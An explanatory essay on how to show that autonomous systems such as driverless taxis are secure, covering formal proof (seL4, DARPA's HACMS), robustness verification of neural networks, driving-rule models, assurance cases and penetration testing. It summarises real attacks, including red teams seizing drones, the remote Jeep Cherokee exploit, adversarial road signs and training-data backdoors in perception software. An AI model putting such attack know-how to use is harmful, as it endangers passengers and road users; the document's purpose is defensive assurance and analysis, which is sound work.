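# Showing that a safety-critical autonomous system is secure: proof, testing, field trials, assurance cases and the "reasonably practicable" standard

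## What has to be shown, and why an autonomous system makes it hard

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without a person directing it from moment to moment. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example, but drones, ships and medical devices can also be autonomous. Engineers call such a system safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Before it goes into service, somebody has to judge whether it is fit for use, based on evidence such as proofs about the software, reports from people who tried to break into it, and the accident record of vehicles already on the road. Collecting and organising this evidence is called assurance. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, describes assurance as a compelling case that a system deserves trust, and warns that assurance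 guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 driverless taxis in one city, each driving 50,000 miles a year, for a fleet total of 50 million. The company trained the perception software, which detects pedestrians, vehicles and signs, on a large collection of labelled images. It sends new versions of the software to the cars over the mobile network, and control-room staff use the same network to help a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. The taxis were designed for the city's streets and freeways in ordinary weather. The places, speeds, weather and other conditions they were designed for make up the fleet's operating domain.

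### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, whatever the cause. Security is the ability to withstand people who deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from its environment. Many languages have a single word for both, such as German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017, *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*). Engineering, however, has had a separate profession for each, with its own standards and regulators.

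Some problems affect only safety or only security. A taxi that brakes late because of a worn brake pad is unsafe, but no attacker is involved. A thief who copies passengers' trip records breaches the company's security but injures nobody. In other cases the two overlap. Guidance from the University of York uses the example of an experimental vehicle whose planning software sets a target speed. An attacker who fed the planner false data could make the vehicle hit obstacles that its laser sensor had already detected. The attacker could also create a hazard by triggering the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

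Bloomfield and colleagues argue more generally that security changes the estimate of how likely each hazard is to end in an accident, though not the list of hazards, because the analyst can no longer assume that nobody is trying to cause harm. Suppose a pattern of glare blinds the taxis' perception software, and a taxi meets it by chance once in 10 million miles. A single taxi would then meet it about once in 200 years, and the whole fleet about five times a year. An attacker who discovers the pattern can reproduce it with a lamp at a busy crossing every evening. The fault is the same, but its frequency now depends on the attacker's skill and motives, so the figure of once in 10 million miles is no longer useful.

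This reasoning underlies the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" and the practice of security-informed safety, in which engineers include deliberate attack in the safety analysis. *Security-informed safety* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), likewise calls a safety justification "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security. The slogan is best read as a claim about what a company can justify. An insecure taxi may carry passengers for years without hurting anyone because nobody attacks it, but the company cannot properly call it safe without a good reason to say that this will continue.

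Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, accept that a system must be secure to be safe, but add that security features can make a safe system unsafe. For example, a check on every message to the brakes keeps out forged commands, but if the check runs slowly or breaks down, it also delays or blocks genuine ones.

A fleet can also have a good overall safety record and still be insecure. 林 (2026), in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*, interviewed Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, who named hacking as the biggest risk of driverless taxis but still considered them generally safer than human drivers, perhaps five or even ten times safer with enough support. These views are compatible because the comparison with human drivers concerns ordinary miles, while the worry about hacking concerns an event that may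 not have happened yet. Regulators do not always give security flaws and accidents the same weight. Leverett and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration told hospitals in 2015 to stop using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, a year after a researcher showed that an outsider could change its dosage settings over WiFi. At the time of their report, no cyberattack had killed a hospital patient, while accidents with pumps had killed a good many without leading to recalls.

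A security claim means little until it specifies the attackers. Engineers do this in a threat model, which sets out who may attack and with what access, skill and resources. Safety cases often leave such assumptions about the environment implicit, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that they must be made explicit when the case also covers security. The taxi company might assume a criminal with a laptop and no inside help, or a hostile state that has bribed a supplier. Equipment that withstands the criminal may not withstand the state. A threat model that was reasonable when the cars were new may also be out of date halfway through their working lives, since attackers improve and old protections weaken. Attackers can also undermine the evidence itself, since a software tool they have tampered with could insert malicious code or fail to report the faults it finds.

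Whatever protective measures the company puts in place, some risk will remain. This is called residual risk, and it includes attacks that the designers judged too unlikely to defend against and attacks that they didn't think of.

### Why autonomy makes the judgement harder

Railway signals and chemical plants, like driverless cars, need to be both safe and secure. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that autonomy adds difficulty because the machines operate without human control in complex surroundings, pursue objectives their makers have only partly specified, and often use machine learning. It also argues that established safety principles still hold, but that the methods for applying them need revision.

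Learned components cause much of the difficulty. In conventional engineering, engineers break a general requirement into more detailed ones and finally into lines of code, so an inspector can trace each line back to its purpose. Nobody has written a complete definition of a pedestrian in this way, so the company trains the perception software on many pictures of pedestrians. In Dstl's account, this training data becomes a partial expression of the requirement. Testers can measure how often the software is right on a set of test pictures, but the result gives rather less confidence about pictures the cameras will capture in new conditions. If the software fails a test, the engineers may not know what to change. An attacker may also need to alter only a small part of the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the software's behaviour in circumstances the attacker chooses.

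A simple rule such as "if in doubt, stop" is not enough to make up for the missing specification. Dstl's guide gives the example of a stationary vehicle, which may be safe in a parking space but may well be unsafe in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. Alexander and colleagues find the same difficulty in a much simpler machine, an imaginary scanner that reads medical images. It can recommend treatment, give the all-clear or ask for another image, and each does some harm when it is the wrong choice.

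The taxis also work in an open environment, where no list of possible situations is ever complete. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) concludes that some safety-relevant incidents are inevitable in such a setting. Defining an operating domain narrows the problem, but changing conditions can put a road outside that domain, and the software has to detect the change for itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi subsidiary, came to a stretch of 40 mph road that heavy rain had flooded and made impassable, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. In such conditions, the software might slow a car down but still drive it into the water.

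That one encounter led to the recall of 3,791 driving systems (NHTSA, 2026), because every car in a fleet runs the same program or one of a few versions of it. In an earlier recall, Waymo identified 1,212 affected systems by their software release and estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). A thousand human drivers would not all start making the same mistake overnight. At the imaginary taxi company, a worn brake pad disables one car, but a flaw that lets an outsider stop one taxi may let the same person stop all 1,000 within a minute. This risk would not show up in the average accident rate for previous years, which could still be low.

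Sharing a program also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every car. A US "recall" of driverless software need not bring any vehicle back to a garage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo owned all the affected vehicles and had updated every one before it filed the report.

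Frequent updates create a difficulty, however, because evidence about one version of the software may not apply to the next. Dstl advises testing again whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes. An update may also fail to fully fix the fault it was meant to correct. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might take a car into a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued an update on 6 November to reduce the problem, but within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones. The company filed two further recalls on 19 November, shortly after California had barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis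 from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and dealt with police hand signals as well as closed lanes.

Security is another reason to revisit old conclusions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that engineers review their hazard analysis periodically, and whenever they update a safety-related component or learn of a new threat. The taxi company may therefore have to reassess safety when it has changed nothing, because someone has published a new method of attack.

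Updates and human assistance both require a connection to the car, and an attacker could use any connection to get in. Engineers once took comfort in the "air gap", the physical separation of a safety system from outside networks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the air gap was often a myth even in 2013, and a fleet that depends on remote help has none by design. If the company cut the connection, it could no longer repair a dangerous fault quickly.

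### What "proof" can mean

Companies and journalists alike speak of "proving" that such a system is safe or secure, and the word covers at least three different things.

One kind of proof is a mathematical theorem. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program or design meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking the steps. The conclusion follows with certainty from the premises, but the premises may not describe a real car on a real road. Even people in this field have disagreed about what "proof" means. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) recounts the controversy over VIPER, the first microprocessor sold with the claim that its design was "proven correct". *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) identifies two conceptions of proof behind such disputes. Logicians tend to mean a formal proof, in which every step follows from explicit rules, while mathematicians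 usually accept a rigorous argument that persuades competent readers.

A statistical inference uses a sample, such as the miles that the taxis have driven so far, to estimate a rate with a stated level of confidence. More miles make the estimate more precise but cannot make it certain. The estimate holds for the future only if the future resembles the sample, and new software or a new attacker can make the future different.

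People also say that a lawyer or an engineer has "proved" a case by making a reasoned argument for it. Such an argument can combine theorems, statistics, test reports and expert judgement to support conclusions that none of these could support alone, but a single overlooked fact may overturn it. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues write that the arguments linking evidence to a claim may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. They doubt that trials and driving experience will be enough by themselves, especially when security threats are considered. They are no more hopeful about proving theorems about perception software, which they call "notoriously difficult to specify, let alone, verify".

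### Three claims about the taxi fleet

A claim, in the vocabulary of assurance, is a statement that is either true or false and needs support. Suppose that the taxi company makes these three:

- (a) No outsider can command the brakes remotely.
- (b) The taxis cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.
- (c) The remaining risk of attack is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

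Claim (a) is a universal denial, so one successful intruder would refute it. It seems to call for a proof, but its terms have to be defined first. The threat model has to specify whether a criminal with a stolen control-room password is an outsider, and whether a false road-closure message that makes the car stop counts as a command to the brakes. Claim (b) is about a rate, so it needs statistics and a fair comparison with human drivers on the same kinds of road in similar weather. Neither claim implies the other. The fleet could have an excellent record over 50 million miles despite an undiscovered route to the brakes, or it could be impossible to hack but bad at noticing cyclists.

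Claim (c) depends on judgement more than the others do. It requires an estimate of a residual risk for which there may be no past incidents to count, and then a decision about how much money and inconvenience a further reduction would justify. In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues expected that demonstrating claim (c) for security risks would be "problematical".

For each claim, the company has to ask what a given piece of evidence shows. It also has to fit the pieces together, and engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The practice of arguing for safety and security together is still young. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument and set out to supply a framework. Somebody must also decide how much evidence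 and how much protection are enough. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect some uncertainty to remain however good the methods become, because the system and its surroundings are so complex.

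## What mathematical proof can and cannot establish

A single successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system with a clean record may still have a flaw that nobody has found. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of attack without waiting to see what happens, but only for a written description of the system and under stated assumptions.

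### Why observation cannot show that a system is secure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, divides all possible systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that will not, and assumes only that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. If thieves empty a bank account, its password did not protect it. But an account that has not been emptied does not show that its password is secure, because the owner wants indefinite protection and the theft may come next year. Observation can therefore show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure.

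Adding a deadline to a security claim would make it possible to check, but too late for a regulator, who needs the answer before the cars go into service. For example, anyone could check the claim "no outsider will command a taxi's brakes during 2027" on 1 January 2028, provided that the victims of any attack had noticed it.

Herley extends this argument to security advice. Suppose a consultant tells the taxi company that any car without a certain message filter is insecure. To refute this, the company would have to produce a secure car that lacks the filter, but no observation can establish that a car is secure. A new attack can always be a reason to add a protective measure, but no experience can justify dropping one. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but even this does not refute the advice against such passwords.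 As a partial remedy, he proposes stating the conditions in which a measure should make a visible difference, so that people can check whether it does.

Engineers can redefine "secure" as meeting a set of written goals, such as rejecting every message without a valid signature. Testers can check whether a car meets those goals, but an attacker may find a route that the goals do not cover and hurt the passengers anyway. Engineers might instead call a car secure only if a bad outcome *cannot* happen. That definition would rule out harm, but nobody can observe that an outcome is impossible, so somebody has to prove it from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do.

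"Secure" in the formal sense is a different claim from "will not be harmed". The formal claim, that a description of the system has listed properties under listed assumptions, can be certain, while "will not be harmed" is a prediction about a physical car. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare the problem with Newton's formula for falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum. Near the ground, that assumption is good enough for a brick but not for a feather, and we can learn this only from experience with bricks and feathers.

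Herley objects to claims that a security measure is *necessary*. His objection doesn't apply to a proof that a design is *sufficient* to stop an attack, given certain assumptions, because a successful attack would expose the error.

In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) accepts that nobody can guarantee the security of a large system, but thinks that defences can still improve, one counterexample at a time. In his scheme, engineers prove that the software has the required properties, then attackers try to break the real system. If they succeed, the engineers work out which assumption, property or part of the model was wrong, correct it, repair the software and repeat the proof. Böhme takes this pattern from Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which theories and theorems improve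 through attempts to refute them.

Böhme describes researchers who examined two processor designs, each with a proof that it could protect a program from other software on the same chip. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a working attack that exploited each one. Correcting a false assumption does more than patching a single bug, because the new proof then covers every attack of that kind within the model. But Böhme's procedure stops when the attackers can't find anything more, and by Herley's argument that doesn't show that nothing is left to find. The procedure can make a system more secure, but the company still wouldn't know how secure it was.

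### How far proof has reached: the seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel kept very small by moving most functions outside it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed to be the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

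They worked with three descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the program itself, 8,700 lines of C. The team proved that the C program can do only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one does, so the C program never departs from the abstract specification. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

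The proof assumes nothing about how other programs on the computer behave, so it covers malicious ones too. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, and no other program can subvert it with a malformed request or a buffer overflow, an attack that writes data past the end of the space reserved for it. The team also proved that every request to the kernel eventually finishes.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can take *any* program and decide whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This rules out only a universal method, so people are wrong when they sometimes conclude that nobody can prove anything important about a real program. Whether a program ever finishes is the textbook undecidable question, yet Klein and colleagues proved that every request to seL4 finishes. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to prove things about, as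 the seL4 team did by running the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off. As Böhme remarks, the theoretical limits have never stopped progress in practice.

Labour is a more serious obstacle. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues report that the work took about 20 person-years, 9 on general tools and methods and 11 on the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. They expected that a similar project could build and verify a kernel in 8 person-years, about twice their estimate for building one conventionally without a proof.

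Verification found 144 defects in the kernel, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an effort to adapt it to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, that could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because a few student projects are not a thorough test campaign, but it shows how many ordinary bugs can survive in software that people are already using.

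Changes to the software require more proof work. One small new function took a day to design and write, and updating the proof took less than a week. A set of larger additions took several months to build and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify again. If the taxi company had a proof of its whole driving program, and each update took months to verify, the company would have to choose between keeping the proof up to date and releasing repairs promptly.

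### What the seL4 proof leaves out

Klein and colleagues stated that they assumed the hardware worked, the compiler translated C correctly into machine instructions, and 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. They also left about 1,200 lines of start-up code unverified, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified.

Some of these gaps have since closed. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a further proof that the machine code correctly implements the C program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They also cover proofs about which programs may change or read which data. But *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a 2019 presentation, still listed three limitations: the kernel's start-up was unverified, the model of the processor's memory system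 was simplified, and nobody had ruled out leaks through timing.

Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start them early, which leaves small differences in running time. The Spectre attack measures those differences to work out secret data. Böhme counts Spectre as a violation of seL4's proven confidentiality, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by members of the seL4 team, places timing outside the scope of the proof. Both descriptions are fair. The theorem is still true, but a customer who took "confidential" in its everyday sense would have been misled. A stronger proof could require that running time never depends on a secret, but Böhme points out that each precise version of this rule covers only some of the techniques that processors use.

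The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that their proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification, but they reply that the specification is a third of the program's size and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily. The work is still not easy. According to Böhme, a leading researcher in the field needed a week to understand the seL4 proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

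### Attacking vehicles built on verified software

A kernel is only one part of a vehicle. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the American defence research agency DARPA, investigated whether verified software could protect whole vehicles. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the programme assumed that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but could not touch the vehicle, and that the hardware worked correctly. It concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once, which is also the taxi company's main worry.

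A red team of professional penetration testers began by attacking the original vehicles for six weeks. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers.

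The engineers then rebuilt the software. They wrote critical parts in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors, and used other tools to prove properties of the overall design. One computer controlled the flight and another, the mission computer, handled external communications. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* how seL4 divided the mission computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including the links to the ground station and the flight computer. The other held the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux and which the engineers did not trust.

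For the first rebuilt quadcopter, Fisher and colleagues report proofs of three properties:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that rely on memory errors fail.
- The aircraft discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motors.

The red team had another six weeks with the full source code and design documents but could not break in. In later phases the team also attacked from inside the vehicles, starting from their non-critical components. Cofer and colleagues report that it found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission with a safety pilot on board while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The red team had full control of the camera's partition. The attack compromised some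 subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

This is strong evidence that the method works on real machines, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so encryption alone would have stopped some of the attacks. The red team's failure is also an observation, so it has the weakness Herley describes. The proofs strengthen that evidence by explaining why certain kinds of attack should fail, whoever tries them.

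The guarantees had limits. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, and saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who had stolen that user's identity. They also could not promise that commands would arrive, because nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no proof, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The proofs covered components, and the argument from them to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that still threatens drones protected by the HACMS approach alone.

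The design is also harder to apply to taxis, because it works best when the structure of the system can enforce the property that matters. On the helicopter, the captured camera software could at worst send false data to the mission software, which checked it. A taxi's braking depends on data from its cameras and other sensors, so engineers can't isolate the perception software from the driving software, though they can isolate it from the passenger's entertainment screen.

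### Learned components

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so people can prove properties of it, as they can of any other program. The property they usually try to prove is local robustness. A network that classifies a picture *x* as a pedestrian is robust at *x* if it gives the same classification to every picture whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a chosen small number *ε*.

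A verifier can check all those pictures together, though there are too many to test one by one. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs each unit of the network can produce. Suppose one unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If, at the last layer, the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for anything else, this proves that the network will classify every one of the pictures as a pedestrian. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so a failed attempt does not show that the network would misclassify any of the pictures.

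A successful proof establishes that the network's answer stays the same near *x*, but not that the answer is right. If the network mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, a robustness proof shows only that it will make the same mistake for every picture near that one. "Near" also covers only small changes. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than *ε*, although a person would see almost the same scene. The attacker with a lamp at the crossing does not have to keep his changes small either.

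A proof that the network recognises pedestrians would need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has written. Proof can do more when a network's inputs already have a physical meaning. If a network receives an obstacle's distance and speed and chooses how hard to brake, engineers can specify that it must brake firmly whenever the obstacle is close and approaching fast, and try to prove this for the whole range of distances and speeds. Such a proof would not establish that the perception system had measured the real obstacle's distance and speed correctly.

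### Driving rules and other people's behaviour

Engineers have applied the same idea to driving decisions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five rules of ordinary driving, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

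The rule about the car in front depends on a safe distance. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car brakes hard, the rear car goes on accelerating until it has had time to respond, and then it brakes less sharply than the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it then applies, and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance that the front car covers.

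The proof that the rear car never hits the front one, as long as neither drives backwards, works by induction. Before the rear car starts moving, it has not hit anything. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as the rule requires, and the definition of the safe distance ensures that either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops in time. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous moment.

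Suppose a taxi follows another car at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then a little over 29 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops 5 metres sooner than the model allows for, and in the worst case the taxi hits it. The theorem is still correct, because it applies only to front cars that brake no harder than *B*. A larger *B* would cover more drivers but require longer gaps, and with no limit on *B* the taxi would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state this limitation and want regulators to set *B*, which is sensible because the choice depends on how much risk to accept to keep traffic flowing.

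If the model's assumptions hold, the taxi will not *cause* a crash, and there would be no crashes if everybody followed the rules. The taxi could still be in a crash, because a car hemmed in on a busy highway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. This guarantee is a reasonable aim for safety among ordinary drivers, but it offers less security against a hostile driver, who can brake harder than *B* or feed the taxi a false distance.

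### Proof inside an assurance case: a nuclear inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) shows how proof can supply evidence for a larger argument. Its example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A small supervising program, the safety wrapper, sits between the navigation software and the motors. It lets the robot patrol at full speed when radiation is low, slows it down above one threshold and stops it above a higher one. While the robot is slowed or stopped, the wrapper also ignores commands from the operator.

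They used model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a model can reach. The wrapper's model had 209 such states, and the checker confirmed that the wrapper can never get stuck with no possible next step. A second tool assessed probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. The team also wrote software that turns this second tool's results into part of an assurance case and rebuilds that part whenever someone changes the listed properties. This could spare engineers much of the copying that makes such documents go out of date.

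The study also contains a formula that does not match its description, which is that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode. The formula requires only that, at some point, the radiation is at warning level while the robot is in the slow mode. A robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next could satisfy it, and a robot that never met any radiation would fail. A more faithful formula would require the right response to every warning. A checker cannot detect this kind of mistake because it checks only the formula, and automatic transfer would carry the mistake into the assurance case.

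The scenario is illustrative, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave learned components and monitoring during operation to future work. The design is still promising, because nobody has to prove that the navigation software is always right if a much smaller program can stop the robot when that software is wrong. This approach suits the nuclear robot because stopping is usually safe in a nuclear store and a radiation reading is a single number. For a self-driving taxi on a level crossing, stopping can be dangerous, and no single number measures the hazards.

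### When AI writes the proof

Language models can now write proofs for computers to check, which could change how much the method costs. Klein and colleagues note that Isabelle can export its proofs in a form that a small, separate program can check again, so a reader need not trust the author's skill or honesty. A proof written by a machine can therefore be as good as one written by a person, provided that the author has not slipped in an extra assumption and the checker is sound.

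This closes the part of the gap that is due to labour. If a model could do most of the work that took the seL4 team 11 person-years, far more software would be worth verifying. The labour saved on updates might matter even more to the taxi company, which could then ask for a new proof with each release instead of choosing between proving a release and shipping it quickly.

A person still has to read the specification. For seL4, the abstract specification was 4,900 lines, a small fraction of the proof but still a lot to read carefully. If the company lets a model write the specification as well, it may get a valid proof of something nobody wanted, or of a statement so weak that almost any program satisfies it. A cheaper proof also doesn't establish whether the processor leaks secrets through timing, or how hard other drivers brake.

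### Can the taxi company prove claim (a)?

Claim (a), that no outsider can command the brakes remotely, must be stated precisely before anyone can prove it. The company can replace it with the narrower claim that the brake controller acts on a network message only if the message carries a valid company signature. HACMS proved a very similar claim for its quadcopter, so this is a realistic goal for the message-handling software, even if the rest of the car is far too complicated to verify.

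Such a proof would exclude forged messages and, with memory safety, many of the programming errors that let intruders take over a computer. But the original claim could still fail. A criminal with a stolen control-room password could send messages with valid signatures. An intruder who can approve software updates could replace the verified program. A timing leak might reveal the signing key.

An attacker may not need to send a message. If the taxis stop whenever they lose contact with the control room, anyone with a radio jammer can make them brake. Someone who shines a lamp into the cameras, or holds up a picture of a pedestrian, may get the same result without touching the network. The company could make the theorem true by defining "command" narrowly enough to exclude these cases, but an attacker could still use them to stop a taxi on a level crossing with a passenger inside.

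## Attack tests and years of service: what an unbroken record says about security

Attack tests can cover routes that a proof leaves out, because the testers work on the real vehicle and may try anything they think of. A company can also cite years of service with no known successful attack. It is hard to say what follows about security from such a record, or from testers failing to break in.

### The Jeep Cherokee

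*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the car industry responded to earlier research. In 2010, researchers from two American universities showed that someone connected to a car's internal network could stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that such a person would have to be in the car, and could just as well cut a cable. The researchers repeated the attack remotely a year later, but did not identify the car. When Valasek and Miller produced similar effects in a Ford and a Toyota, again with a physical connection, Toyota replied that it concentrated on preventing wireless attacks and believed its systems were "robust and secure".

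Valasek and Miller then set out to attack an ordinary car from a distance. They compared the designs of many models and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which was within their budget and had many outside connections, a simple internal network and computer-controlled steering and brakes. According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, the car was unaltered from the dealer and the work took several months. By the end, they could affect the steering and brakes of such a car anywhere in the United States without touching it. They demonstrated this to *Wired* during a test drive. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that they cut the transmission and later the brakes, and that the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

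Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, objected that the attack had required "unique and extensive technical knowledge", long physical access to a vehicle and a great deal of time (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Fiat-Chrysler releases fix for 1.4m vehicles after hackers take control*). This describes the research fairly, but an attacker has to do it only once. The researchers had long access to their own Jeep, and what they learned worked on hundreds of thousands of others. Someone who wanted to attack the imaginary taxi fleet could likewise spend a year studying one scrapped taxi.

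The experiment refuted the claim that an attacker needs physical access to the victim's car. It doesn't show how common such flaws are, because Valasek and Miller picked the Jeep as a promising target. They also warn against concluding that other makers' cars are more secure.

In a chronology sent to the US regulator, FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, said that an outside penetration test had found a potential vulnerability in its cars' radios in January 2014. The supplier started work on it immediately, and new cars had a first set of improvements from July 2014. Cars already on the road got no improvements until July 2015, 18 months after the test. The company said that many of these vehicles had been in use for up to three years with no known real-world intrusion. It denied that the vulnerability was a defect, but recalled the cars at the regulator's request.

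As far as anyone knows, the claim about the three years was true. But during those years, a person with the right knowledge could have disabled a stranger's brakes from across the country, and nothing in the clean record indicated this flaw.

Owners' complaints were also poor evidence of real attacks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing report on the recall, lists 30 complaints and field reports in which owners suspected hacking, among about 1.4 million vehicles. Investigators confirmed none of them. Owners had submitted 26 of the 30 after the *Wired* article, so the number of reports followed the publicity.

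### Fooling cameras and laser sensors

An attacker who can't get into a car's computers may still be able to change what its sensors pick up. Researchers have known for years that altered road signs can mislead image-recognition software, but they had mostly tested this on research software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested altered signs on four production cars from best-selling brands. The attackers knew nothing about the cars' software and could only change a sign's appearance. They tried to make the car miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign.

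The team reproduced three published attacks, each in two versions, and tested 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, with three runs for each. The attacks failed in every run of 28 combinations and succeeded in every run of the other two, both of which targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

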